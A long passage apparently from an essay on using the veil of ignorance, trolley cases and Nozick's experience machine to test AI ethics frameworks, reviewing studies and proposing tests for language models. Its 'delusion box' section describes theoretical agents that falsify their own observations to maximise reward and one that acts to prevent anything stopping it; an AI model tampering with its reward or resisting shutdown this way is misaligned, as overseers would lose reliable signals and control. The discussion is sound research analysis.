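Rawls rejected the probabilities because his parties know nothing about how many people occupy each position, so they have no evidence for assigning equal chances or any others. He argued that they would use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He didn't think maximin was sensible in general, but he thought it suited choices in which the chances are unknown, people care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the other options might turn out intolerably badly. Rawls thought the original position had all three features, because the parties are choosing the terms of their whole lives and cannot renegotiate.

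Harsanyi objected that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, since a car might hit them. This is a good argument against maximin as a general rule, but Rawls could accept it. They disagree about whether the original position is special enough to need maximin.

Three imaginary societies show how much depends on the answer. Each has three groups of equal size, and the numbers are the groups' incomes.

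| Society | Lowest income | Average income | Average logarithm of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 10 | 10 | 2.30 |
| (6, 15, 27) | 6 | 16 | 2.60 |
| (2, 20, 35) | 2 | 19 | 2.41 |

Maximin selects the first society, and maximizing the average selects the third. A compromise rule, which maximizes the average among societies where everyone gets at least 5, selects the second.

The last column applies Harsanyi's rule to people who benefit less from extra income the richer they are. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, so going from 2 to 4 is worth as much as going from 20 to 40. This also picks the second society. If the numbers in the table were already utilities, taking logarithms would be a mistake, and Harsanyi's rule would pick the third. A program's input must therefore specify whether the numbers are incomes or utilities.

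The compromise rule's choice depends on where the floor is set. A floor of 2 or less selects the third society, one above 2 and up to 6 selects the second, and one above 6 and up to 10 selects the first. Less obviously, the choice under Harsanyi's rule depends on how cautious people are assumed to be. Economists often write the utility of income *x* as *x*^(1−*γ*)/(1−*γ*), where a larger *γ* means a more cautious person and *γ* = 1 stands for the logarithm. The third society wins if *γ* is below about 0.6, the second if *γ* is between about 0.6 and 2.6, and the first if it is higher. So a program that picks (10, 10, 10) may be using maximin, or it may be averaging the utilities of a very cautious person.

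Group sizes also affect which society has the highest average income. If the poorest group made up 90% of each society and the other two groups 5% each, the averages would be 10, 7.5 and 4.55, and even someone who judged by average income would choose the first society. Maximin selects the same society whatever the group sizes are, so Rawls's parties can use it without knowing them.

Maximin also does not favor equality in itself. If the second society were (11, 15, 27), it would rank above (10, 10, 10). Leben explains that Rawls allowed inequalities of wealth because incentives to work harder may leave even the poorest better off.

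### The trolley case behind the veil

Now put the six people from Switch behind the veil, so that none of them knows who will be on which track. With 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, and the worst-off listed first, the options are:

- Do nothing: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)
- Turn the trolley: (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six survives with probability 1/6 if the trolley goes straight on and 5/6 if it turns, so Harsanyi's rule favours turning it. Plain maximin ranks the two options equally, because the worst outcome is death either way. A refinement called leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second worst-off person, who dies if the trolley goes straight on and lives if it turns, so it also favours turning.

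Footbridge produces exactly the same lists, so the two rules, of three, that seem to succeed here also recommend pushing the man. The lists match because the veil hides who pushes whom as well as each person's identity.

A defender of Rawls could answer that the parties behind the veil choose principles for a society, not single acts. A rule that lets anyone sacrifice a bystander to save five people would have effects beyond trolley accidents. If surgeons could seize healthy patients for their organs, people would stay away from hospitals. The parties might therefore prefer a right not to be sacrificed, even though each of them would be more likely to survive a trolley accident without it. To compute that answer, a program would need a model of how people behave under each rule, which is much harder to write than two lists of ones and zeros.

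### Leben's collision algorithm

Leben has used the veil to decide single cases anyway. He proposed that a driverless car facing an unavoidable crash should apply maximin to each person's probability of survival. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post summarising the proposal, describes these steps:

1. For each action, find the lowest survival probability of anyone involved.
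2. Choose the action for which this lowest probability is highest.
3. If actions tie, remove the tied value and compare what is left. If nothing separates them, choose at random.

In the post's example, a car with one passenger can either brake and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall. The last two columns of the table below follow from the others.

| Action | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest | Average |
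|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

The algorithm makes the car brake. Compared with swerving, this raises the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points but lowers the expected number of survivors from 3.97 to 1.19. It would do the same with forty pedestrians. If the pedestrians' 0.05 and the passenger's 0.01 were swapped, the car would swerve, though the expected number of survivors for each option would hardly change. Estimates from crash records are unlikely to be accurate enough for a decision that depends on a four-point difference.

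Programmers can easily get the third step wrong. In Switch, a program that removes one 0 from each of the two lists and compares the next person is using leximin, and turns the trolley. But the post's wording is to eliminate the tied values from the analysis. A program that follows this literally deletes all the zeros, which leaves a single 1 in one list and five 1s in the other. The lowest remaining value is then 1 in both, so the program tosses a coin between killing one person and killing five. Verification should catch this difference, provided someone has first decided which procedure is intended.

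According to the blog post, one of the three objections Leben considers is that survival is not all that matters, since the young have more years to lose. Leben replies that the payoffs could include expected healthy years, although the car would then need everyone's medical information. Another objection is that the algorithm rewards vulnerability. It saves the passenger from the wall because hitting it would be slightly deadlier, which might give people a reason to take fewer precautions. The post plausibly calls this worry overstated, because such crashes are rare and precautions help in all other crashes.

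The last objection is that braking is the wrong answer. Leben replies that someone who did not know who they would be might favour maximin, and that every rule gives counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The second reply is fair, but it creates a problem for anyone who tests machines on dilemmas, because an intuitive verdict can hardly count in an algorithm's favour if a counterintuitive one does not count against it.

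The first reply is weaker. Leben argues for maximin in *Ethics for Robots* by saying that nobody behind the veil would agree to enslave all Norwegians, since they are just as likely to be Norwegian themselves. But equal likelihood is Harsanyi's assumption. A selfish person with an equal chance of being any of the five people in the car example would want the car to swerve, because their chance of surviving is 79% if it swerves and 24% if it brakes. Rawls could resist this by refusing to assign any probabilities to the positions, but Leben can't, because his own argument treats them as equally likely.

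Applying maximin to probabilities is also odd. Rawls's theory concerns the distribution of primary goods, which people need whatever else they want. Life is one of them, but it is not obvious that a 5% chance of life is. After the crash each person will be alive or dead, and either action could leave someone dead, so applying maximin to the final results would produce a tie. The algorithm avoids the tie by averaging over the ways the crash could go for each person, but it does not average over which person one might be.

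That combination can reasonably be defended on the grounds that people often accept a risk for their own benefit, whereas a benefit to the pedestrians does not compensate the passenger for dying. But this is a moral claim about the separateness of persons, and it does not follow from self-interest behind a veil. It also leaves open how much priority the worst-off should get. Leximin gives them absolute priority, so a tiny improvement for one person outweighs a huge loss for any number of people who are only slightly better off.

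Another objection applies to both Harsanyi's rule and Leben's. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018) examines an attempt to derive a harm-minimising rule from self-interest and ignorance of one's position in a future accident. It rejects both the contractarian method and the rule because they ignore the difference between people already involved in the accident and those who are not. A pedestrian on the pavement may think the car should not aim at them, however many people that would save. The six people behind the veil cannot make this complaint because the lists don't show who was in danger to begin with.

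### What people choose behind a veil

Experimenters can put people behind an approximate veil of ignorance and see what they actually choose. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups discuss and choose among four principles for distributing income: the highest minimum, the highest average, the highest average with a floor, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. Paulo and Pölzler report that most groups chose the highest average with a floor, and no group chose Rawls's difference principle, which favours the highest minimum. Other researchers have replicated the result.

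Most groups preferred something like the (6, 15, 27) society, which neither Rawls nor someone maximising average income would pick. This result counts against Rawls's prediction, but Paulo and Pölzler think its philosophical relevance is limited. Most such studies hid only the participants' future income, and used income to stand for every other good, including self-respect. Participants also said which principle they themselves preferred, not which one rational representatives of free and equal people would prefer.

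Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, applied the veil to particular dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In their version of Footbridge, people first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people, and said what they would selfishly want the decision-maker to do. The question gave their odds of living as 5 in 6 if the decision-maker pushed and 1 in 6 otherwise. They then judged the ordinary version of the case, and were more likely to approve of pushing than a control group that judged only the ordinary version.

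*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (2021), a later paper by the same group, describes a stricter check from the 2019 work, with 735 participants. Participants considered a driverless car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, as if they were equally likely to be any of the ten people. The other imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger, so they also had to think about probabilities and other people's perspectives, but without impartiality. The first group gave more utilitarian answers to the ordinary question afterwards.

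The reversed odds also gave the second group a selfish reason to side with the passenger. If people tend to stick to their first answer, which is called anchoring, this comparison would exaggerate the effect of the veil. The 2019 paper reports that anchoring does not explain the effects.

The 2021 paper adds a dilemma about the last ventilator in a hospital. A 65-year-old arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, imagining a 50% chance of being either patient made people more willing to give it to the younger one. The change was greatest among older participants, who went from opposing favouring the young to supporting it.

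Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, take their findings as further support for consequentialism. The dilemmas are a poor test of that, because Rawls's rule and Harsanyi's mostly agree on them. If the older patient gets the ventilator, the two people die at 80 and 25, and if the younger one does, they die at 65 and 80. The second option has the higher average and the higher minimum. Leximin also favours saving the greater number in Footbridge and the car case. The participants also received exact odds, which Rawls's parties would not have. So the experiments are good evidence that imagining oneself in every position changes people's moral judgements, but they do not show that people behind a veil prefer totals to minimums.

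In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) propose the veil as an alternative to the two usual ways of choosing values for a machine, which are to collect people's intuitions about cases, as the Moral Machine did, or to start from a moral theory that the developers happen to favour. Across five online studies, 2,508 participants each joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The other three members were really bots, and the four fields ranged from sparse to dense. Participants chose one of two principles for an AI assistant to follow. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose before they knew their field, and the others chose afterwards.

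In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times higher behind the veil. In the larger second study, they were 2.6 times higher, enough to turn an even split into a 72% majority. The effect also appeared in a third study, where participants controlled a character in a real-time game (2.2 times), and in a fourth, where they knew the others were bots (4.5 times).

The effect was not significant in the fifth study, which kept the charts of who would get what but replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B". Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people may need a verbal description to engage in this kind of moral reasoning. Alternatively, participants who read the descriptions may have been partly swayed by the phrase "most disadvantaged".

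The researchers then assigned everyone a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, among people whose new position gave them a selfish reason to switch, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. The veil had no similar effect for the other principle, where the figures were 29% and 33%.

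In the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2%. This counts against the objection, which Harsanyi's followers might raise, that participants were just being cautious about their bonus. One participant wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". Participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have used the word "fair" to justify what they had already picked. But that would not easily explain why participants mentioned fairness more often behind the veil in four of the five studies, including the one with neutral labels.

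These results are compatible with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's, because the tree-harvesting participants had only two options. Someone who wanted a high average with a decent floor could not choose that, and may have chosen to help the disadvantaged as the closest option. Weidinger and colleagues suggest adding such hybrid principles in future studies.

### Language models behind the veil

Researchers can put these questions to a language model too, but it is less clear what the veil would hide from it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that such models reverse Rawls's device. Rawls asked people with particular identities to imagine having none, whereas a language model learns from the writing of enormous numbers of people with different identities. The paper asks whether this "view from everywhere" leads to a recognisable form of impartial reasoning.

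Learning from many people does not guarantee impartiality, since some groups write far more than others and a model may learn their preferences along with their arguments. The veil works on people by making self-interest serve everyone, but a model that owns no field and earns no income has no such interest to redirect. The tester can tell it to maximise its own income, but this turns the question into a calculation whose result depends on how cautious the tester wants the model to be. A model trained on text about Rawls may also choose the option with the highest minimum because that answer is usually associated with the phrase "veil of ignorance".

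*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with human values on how to distribute resources, but a tester can make that comparison without hiding anyone's position behind a veil. To learn what the veil contributes, a tester would need to run the test with and without it, as in the tree-harvesting studies.

The three societies would work for this. The tester could ask the model to advise clients who know which group they will be in. The selfish choice is (10, 10, 10) for a client in the poorest group and (2, 20, 35) for a client in the middle or richest group. No client who knows their position would selfishly choose (6, 15, 27), so a model that switches to it when the client's position is hidden is at least responding to the ignorance. The tester should leave out Rawls's name and the word "veil", and shuffle the order of the societies, because earlier studies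 found that arbitrary labels could reverse a model's choices. The tester should also vary the incomes, so that the model cannot pass by always picking the society in the middle.

### What a pass would mean

The weakest claim one could make for a framework is that it is impartial. A tester can check this by swapping people between positions and seeing whether the choice stays the same. The framework should treat (6, 15, 27) and (27, 6, 15) as the same society, whoever the three groups are. This test would catch a program that favours its owner or one ethnic group. But maximin, the highest average and the average with a floor all pass, and so does a program that always chooses the society with the lowest average, because its choice doesn't depend on who holds which position.

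The check, like a cooperation rate, does not cover anyone the programmer did not list, such as the customers of two shops that agree on high prices. Leben argues that animals and young children belong on the list because they have interests and can gain from cooperation, though he ranks animals lower because he thinks anyone would prefer to live as a human. A program that left them out could still pass every swap test on the remaining names.

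Someone could instead claim that a framework reproduces a particular theorist's principle. Checking that claim is verification, and the veil suits it well if the test uses cases where the rules give different answers. Harsanyi's rule and leximin give the same answer in Switch but different answers in Leben's car example. Even a perfect score would cover only part of Rawls's theory, because he put equal basic liberties ahead of economic gains. He would reject a society that made its poorest members slightly richer by taking away their right to vote, but a program that compares only incomes would score that change as an improvement.

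The last possible claim is that the framework predicts what people choose behind a veil. The correct answers would then come from experiments, and they would change with the number of principles offered and how they are worded. A program could predict every result and still not show which principle is just. Weidinger and colleagues accept this limit on their own results, saying that evidence about people's choices can inform the question of how to align AI systems but cannot settle it.

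## The experience machine as a test of what a system values

To apply maximin or Harsanyi's rule, a program needs a number for how well each person's life goes. The experience machine tests what should go into that number. If a life is good only because of how it feels to the person living it, a designer can measure experience and ignore everything else. The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the thought experiment to argue that something besides experience matters.

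### Nozick's argument and the premise hedonists reject

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could make you think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside, you don't know you are in a tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out and look after them. In the 1974 version you come out every two years to choose the next batch of experiences, while in Nozick's 1989 version you go in for life.

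His target was hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. The argument has three steps:

1. If only experience mattered to how well our lives go, we would have no reason to refuse the machine.
2. We do have reason to refuse it.
3. So something besides experience matters.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so hedonists have to reject one of them, and they usually reject the second. They accept that most people would refuse, but deny that these people have a good reason. People may distrust the machine, feel guilty about their families, or cling to the life they have. Nozick's defenders answer that so many people refuse because contact with reality is good for us. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, this appeal to the best explanation is the most convincing form of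 the argument, because a majority's preference cannot by itself prove that anything is valuable. Surveys can help with this dispute by testing why people refuse.

The first premise holds only if the question is about the person's own good. A utilitarian who thinks only pleasure matters, but counts everyone's, might stay out of the machine to persuade two other people to plug in. A program built on that theory would refuse the machine, and a careless tester would conclude that it values reality.

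Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Finally, the machine confines us to a world no deeper than the one its makers could construct. He then imagined further machines to supply what was missing. A transformation machine would turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be before we plugged in, and a result machine would produce in the world any result we would have produced. Nozick still found it disturbing that these machines would live our lives for us.

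### Putting a number on contact with reality

Suppose a framework scores the experiences in a life from 0 to 100. If it values only experience, it must choose the machine whenever life in the machine scores higher than ordinary life. For example, it must choose the machine if ordinary life scores 60 and life in the machine scores 90.

Now add a weight *w* for contact with reality. Let *r* be 1 for a life in the real world and 0 for a life in the machine, so that the value of a life is

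*V* = *E* + *w*·*r*.

Real life is then worth 60 + *w* and the machine 90, so the framework refuses the machine only when *w* is above 30. A framework can therefore value reality and still accept the machine. With a weight of 20, for example, the machine's extra pleasure, worth 30, outweighs the value placed on reality.

The weight *w* and *r* are both free parameters. Nozick considered a shared machine that gives the same illusion to everyone you care about, each from their own point of view, and thought it might be less objectionable, but still objectionable. An encoder could set *r* to 0 because the shared world is an illusion, or to 0.4 because the other people in it are real. With *w* at 40 and the machine's experiences still at 90, real life scores higher if *r* is 0 (100 against 90), and the shared machine scores higher if *r* is 0.4 (106 against 100).

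A framework could also set *w* separately for each user, based on how much they want to live in reality. It would then refuse the machine for most people and recommend it to the minority who would like to plug in. Nozick rejected this view because he thought contact with reality is valuable whether or not we want it. A tester can distinguish this framework from one that uses the same *w* for everyone only by asking about a user who wants to plug in.

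Nozick also warned readers not to answer by applying a theory they already held. Someone who believes that only experience matters will say that plugging in is fine without testing whether the theory fits the case. A program that calculates *V* can only apply its theory, so its answer cannot be evidence about whether *w* should be zero. The answer can still reveal a bug, for example if a hedonist program outputs a refusal to plug in.

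### The reversed case

In the reversed case, you learn that you have been in an experience machine all along and can leave. If the machine still scores 90 and the real life outside scores 60, the formula gives the same result as before. You should leave if the weight is above 30 and stay if it is below 30. Where you start makes no difference, because *V* has no term for it.

People may have such a term in the form of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. The bias adds an amount *s* to the value of whichever life the person already has. Someone in the real world refuses the machine if 60 + *w* + *s* > 90, which means *w* + *s* > 30. Someone already in the machine leaves if 60 + *w* > 90 + *s*, which means *w* − *s* > 30.

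| *w* | *s* | Offered the machine | Already in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Plugs in | Stays |
| 40 | 0 | Refuses | Leaves |
| 10 | 25 | Refuses | Stays |
| 35 | 10 | Refuses | Stays |

The people in the last two rows give the same answers, but one barely values reality, while the other values it enough that they would refuse the machine even without any bias. So refusing both to enter and to leave shows that people are biased, but not that reality means little to them.

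A tester could separate the two by varying how good the machine is. The person in the last row enters only once the machine beats real life by 45 points, and leaves only once its lead falls below 25. The average of these figures is *w*, and half their difference is *s*.

### What people choose

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard put the reversed case to students who had never studied philosophy. In his 2010 study, an official tells the participants that they are in a machine by mistake, because someone else should have been connected. In the vignette, which the McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, the official offers to erase all memory of the conversation for anyone who stays. Different groups learned different things about the life waiting outside. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported these results:

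| Real life outside | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| No description | 54% |
| A prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. He still defends status quo bias as a rival explanation in a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*.

The prison result is weak evidence about this, because prison is so unpleasant that even someone with a large *w* might stay in the machine. The Monaco result is more informative, because life there is real and probably more enjoyable than a student's. A hedonist and a follower of Nozick should therefore both want to leave the machine, but half of the participants stayed.

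*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that each group had only 24 students. De Brigard also tried a version that described the new life only as nothing like the old one. In that version 59% stayed, compared with 46% when he left out that description, a difference of about three people in groups of this size.

De Brigard's cases also do not exactly reverse Nozick's, because the machine life is the participant's own life so far rather than a life of bliss, and leaving it means losing everyone they know. Basil Smith argued that this exaggerates the apparent bias. Smith's survey covered two countries and was not limited to students. When the wording emphasised having to start again in reality, 71% stayed in the machine.

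Dan Weijers tried to write a version with no built-in status quo. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he gave each student in four first-year classes one of seven scenarios. With Nozick's original, 66 of 79 students (84%) chose reality, but many ignored the instructions when explaining why. By Weijers's count, 34% of those who refused the machine rejected something the scenario stipulated, for instance by worrying that the machine would malfunction, and another 10% added things that were not in the scenario. He put people who found the machine "scary or unnatural" in the second group, which seems unfair because its artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

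Weijers's least biased scenario is about a stranger called Boris. Without knowing it, Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose between the two for the rest of his life. When Weijers asked roughly 80 students which choice would be best for Boris himself, 55% chose the machine.

Acceptance had risen by about 40 percentage points compared with Nozick's version. Weijers tested intermediate scenarios as well, so he could divide up the change:

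- Removing distracting details from the story added 16 points.
- Asking about a stranger instead of the participant added 12.
- Splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12.

Only the last step tested the status quo alone. Asking about a stranger may also loosen people's attachment to their own lives, so status quo bias probably accounts for 12 to 24 of the 40 points. That is a substantial effect, but the wording of the story probably caused much of the change too.

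Weijers later tested Smith's point about relationships on Americans recruited online. The machine in this study provided improved versions of all the user's favourite people. Of the 140 participants who considered it for themselves, 42% accepted. A second group of 101 people also read that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, and 68% accepted.

Weijers takes this to show that people value reality much less when it doesn't include their family and friends. But the result may not help hedonism. Both versions provided the experience of being with loved ones, so a hedonist should value them equally. If participants answer differently when the real people are absent, they seem to care about actual relationships, which is a non-hedonist value. A hedonist could reply that the first group felt guilty about leaving their families, even though they were told to ignore this.

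Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with less invasive devices, including an experience pill and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% accepted the machine and 53% the experience pill. The difference may reflect an aversion to electrodes and tanks, but someone who values reality also gives up less by taking the pill, because it changes how they feel without replacing the world they perceive. Suppose *w* is 40 and the pill user keeps half of their contact with reality. The pill is then worth 90 + 20 = 110, ordinary life 100 and the machine 90, so this person takes the pill and refuses the machine without any bias.

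Some philosophers have argued that such surveys don't matter because untrained people are bad at thought experiments. Guido Löhr tested this by giving several versions of the case to both philosophers and laypeople. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers also answered inconsistently, though slightly less so than the laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, including one philosopher who said their girlfriend would be sad.

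### What survives of the argument

These studies weaken the claim that people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, but they do not support the claim that people value only experience. Even in the Boris case, where one option offered far more pleasure and neither was the status quo, 45% chose real life. Weijers concludes only that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

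Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that many of the 55% who chose the machine for Boris may also value reality but think that a large amount of pleasure is worth more. In the terms used above, their *w* would be greater than zero but smaller than the difference in experience. Rowland sees the same pattern in De Brigard's results, since 87% preferred the machine to prison but only 50% preferred it to Monaco.

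To test this, Rowland rewrote the Boris story so that both lives would be equally happy. Seventy-three of the 81 participants chose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey did not offer the answer that the choice makes no difference, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious flaw. The missing option probably had little effect on the result, because Rowland asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

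In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) raise a more serious objection, which they call the freebie problem. When the experiences are equal, choosing reality requires giving up nothing, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it. Suppose someone is 95% sure that reality has no value of its own and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is worth 20 points. Its expected value is then 1 point, which is enough to decide Rowland's case but far too little to justify turning down an extra 30 points of experience. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that few people are completely certain of hedonism, but it cannot show how much reality matters to them.

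Nozick's 1989 text gives an example that doesn't involve a machine. He describes a person who takes pride in their art and their family, but never finds out that critics secretly sneer at the art, the spouse has affairs and the children detest their parent. Few parents would wish such a life on their child, however good it felt. Neither distrust of technology nor attachment to the status quo can explain that reaction. The freebie problem still applies if we compare this life with an equally happy one without the deception, but a tester can avoid it by making the life without deception somewhat less happy.

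The equal-happiness version can test whether a computational framework values anything besides experience. A program that values only experience must return a tie, so any preference for the real life shows that it values something else too. The answer format has to allow ties, or the program will be forced to pick a side and the tester will mistake an arbitrary choice for a value.

### What language models say

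There seems to be no systematic study of how language models answer the experience machine. The closest thing is Opper's *Should you plug into the Experience Machine?*, an informal poll on the company's website. Opper asked six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whether they should plug in for life to maximise their own well-being, and all six voted no.

The models' answers are weak evidence of what they value. The question used the name "Experience Machine", and GPT-5.5 began its explanation by citing Nozick's case and the lesson philosophers usually draw from it. A model that had only learned the textbook answer would have done the same. The models also agreed with each other more than people did in Weijers's surveys, where between 16% and 68% accepted the machine, depending on the version of the scenario.

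A better test could use the method of a 2026 study, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, which showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The stories differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions. A tester could add a detail to some of them, for example that the main character's friends are simulations, and measure how much extra income or happiness would make up for it. That would give an estimate of *w* without mentioning Nozick or tanks. Running the same stories with a character who already lives among simulated friends would show whether the model also has a status quo bias.

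### The delusion box

A language model that votes no has only expressed a judgement. Computer scientists have studied artificial agents that face the corresponding choice of whether to tamper with their own senses. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) bases its agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to study what an extremely capable agent would do with a given goal.

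Normally such an agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the agent calculates its utility from the history of actions and observations. Ring and Orseau added a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. The box is a function *d* that turns the true observation *o*ᵉ into the one the agent receives, *o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ). The agent writes the program for *d* as part of its action, so it can make itself observe anything it likes. They compared four agents that differ in what they are trying to maximise:

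| Agent | What gives it utility | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal between 0 and 1 in each observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Yes, to make observations predictable |
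| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least *p*, because the agent gets the full reward of 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most *p*·*r̄* + (1 − *p*), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

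*p* > 1/(2 − *r̄*).

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it must be about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If it could fake success in three steps but would need ten to achieve it, faking is worth 2⁷ = 128 times as much, so a probability above 1/128 is enough.

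These agents tamper with their observations for the same reason that a hedonist program plugs into Nozick's machine. Their utility depends only on what they observe, and the box gives them better observations. The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify only its reward and still receive accurate information about its surroundings. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, however, have to replace the observations themselves, which cuts them off from the world much as the tank does.

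The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the delusion box because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for the ideal version of the agent, which already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. But the agent's utility function has no term for whether its experiences are real. Nozick's machine has a library of experiences compiled by other people, and the 1989 version can also include random events. A knowledge-seeking agent might plug into it if it offered more surprises than the outside world, so the agent's refusal of the delusion box is not evidence that it would refuse every illusion.

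These arguments assume that the agent cannot be damaged. When Ring and Orseau let the environment change an agent's code, the reinforcement-learning agent behaved, under certain simplifying conditions, like one whose only aim was to survive. It could give itself full reward at every step, so it only had to prevent anything from stopping it. Nozick told his readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in, but this agent could not ignore it.

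As a remedy, Hibbard (2011) proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent should first use its actions and observations to build a model of the world, and then calculate utility from the state of that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which he cannot see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their well-being, and a delusion that showed him happy dogs would not make the real ones any happier, so he has no reason to want it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a similar mathematical distinction between the "inner" reward and the reward the agent observes after any tampering.

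Hibbard's proposal differs from adding a weight for reality. An agent that gives reality a weight of 35 refuses a machine that is 30 points better but enters one that is 40 points better. Hibbard's agent gains nothing from either machine, because neither improves the things it cares about. This is close to Nozick's point that the deceived person wants their successes to be real, not merely to take pleasure in them.

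Telling the agent what to care about is difficult because its designer has to describe the dogs before the agent has learned a model of the world, and the description may not match anything in the model it eventually learns. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two simple examples and does not prove that it works for agents in general. The approach also protects the agent only from delusions the agent knows about. If someone had connected the agent to a perfect simulation before its first observation, its model would contain simulated dogs, and the agent would look after those.

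## Whether the four cases have answers to score against

A tester can say whether Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent should use the delusion box, because the answer follows from how they defined the agent. To find out whether a system gets ethics right, the tester needs answers that don't depend on how anyone built the system. The four cases differ in how well they can supply such answers, partly because they are different kinds of thing:

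| Case | Kind of thing | What would count as an answer | How far experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem | A choice between harms | Whether one may, or should, throw the switch or push the man | Majorities favour switching and oppose pushing, but many philosophers take neither side |
| Prisoner's dilemma | A game | The best move for a player with given aims | Fully on which move dominates, much less on what a rational or moral player should do |
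| Veil of ignorance | A procedure for choosing principles | The principles people would choose behind the veil | Rawls and Harsanyi derived different principles, and theorists still disagree |
| Experience machine | A test of theories of well-being | Whether a person has good reason to refuse | A large majority would refuse, but philosophers dispute why |

The prisoner's dilemma comes closest to having an answer that anyone can check, but only for a self-interested player. The moral answer depends on which moral theory the tester adds, just as the answer behind the veil of ignorance depends on which decision rule the tester adopts. People can judge the trolley problem and the experience machine without first adopting a theory, so it makes sense to count their verdicts on these two.

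### What philosophers answer

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 1,785 of the 7,685 academic philosophers they invited (23%) completed their 2020 survey for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. About four in five worked in English-speaking countries, and a similar share described their approach as analytic. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* includes three questions about the cases, with these shares accepting or leaning towards each answer:

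| Question | Majority answer | Opposite answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: what ought one to do? | Switch: 63% | Don't switch: 13% | 25% |
| Footbridge: what ought one to do? | Don't push: 56% | Push: 22% | 23% |
| Experience machine: would you enter? | No: 77% | Yes: 13% | 10% |

The rows for the trolley cases add up to slightly more than 100%, partly because respondents could endorse more than one answer.

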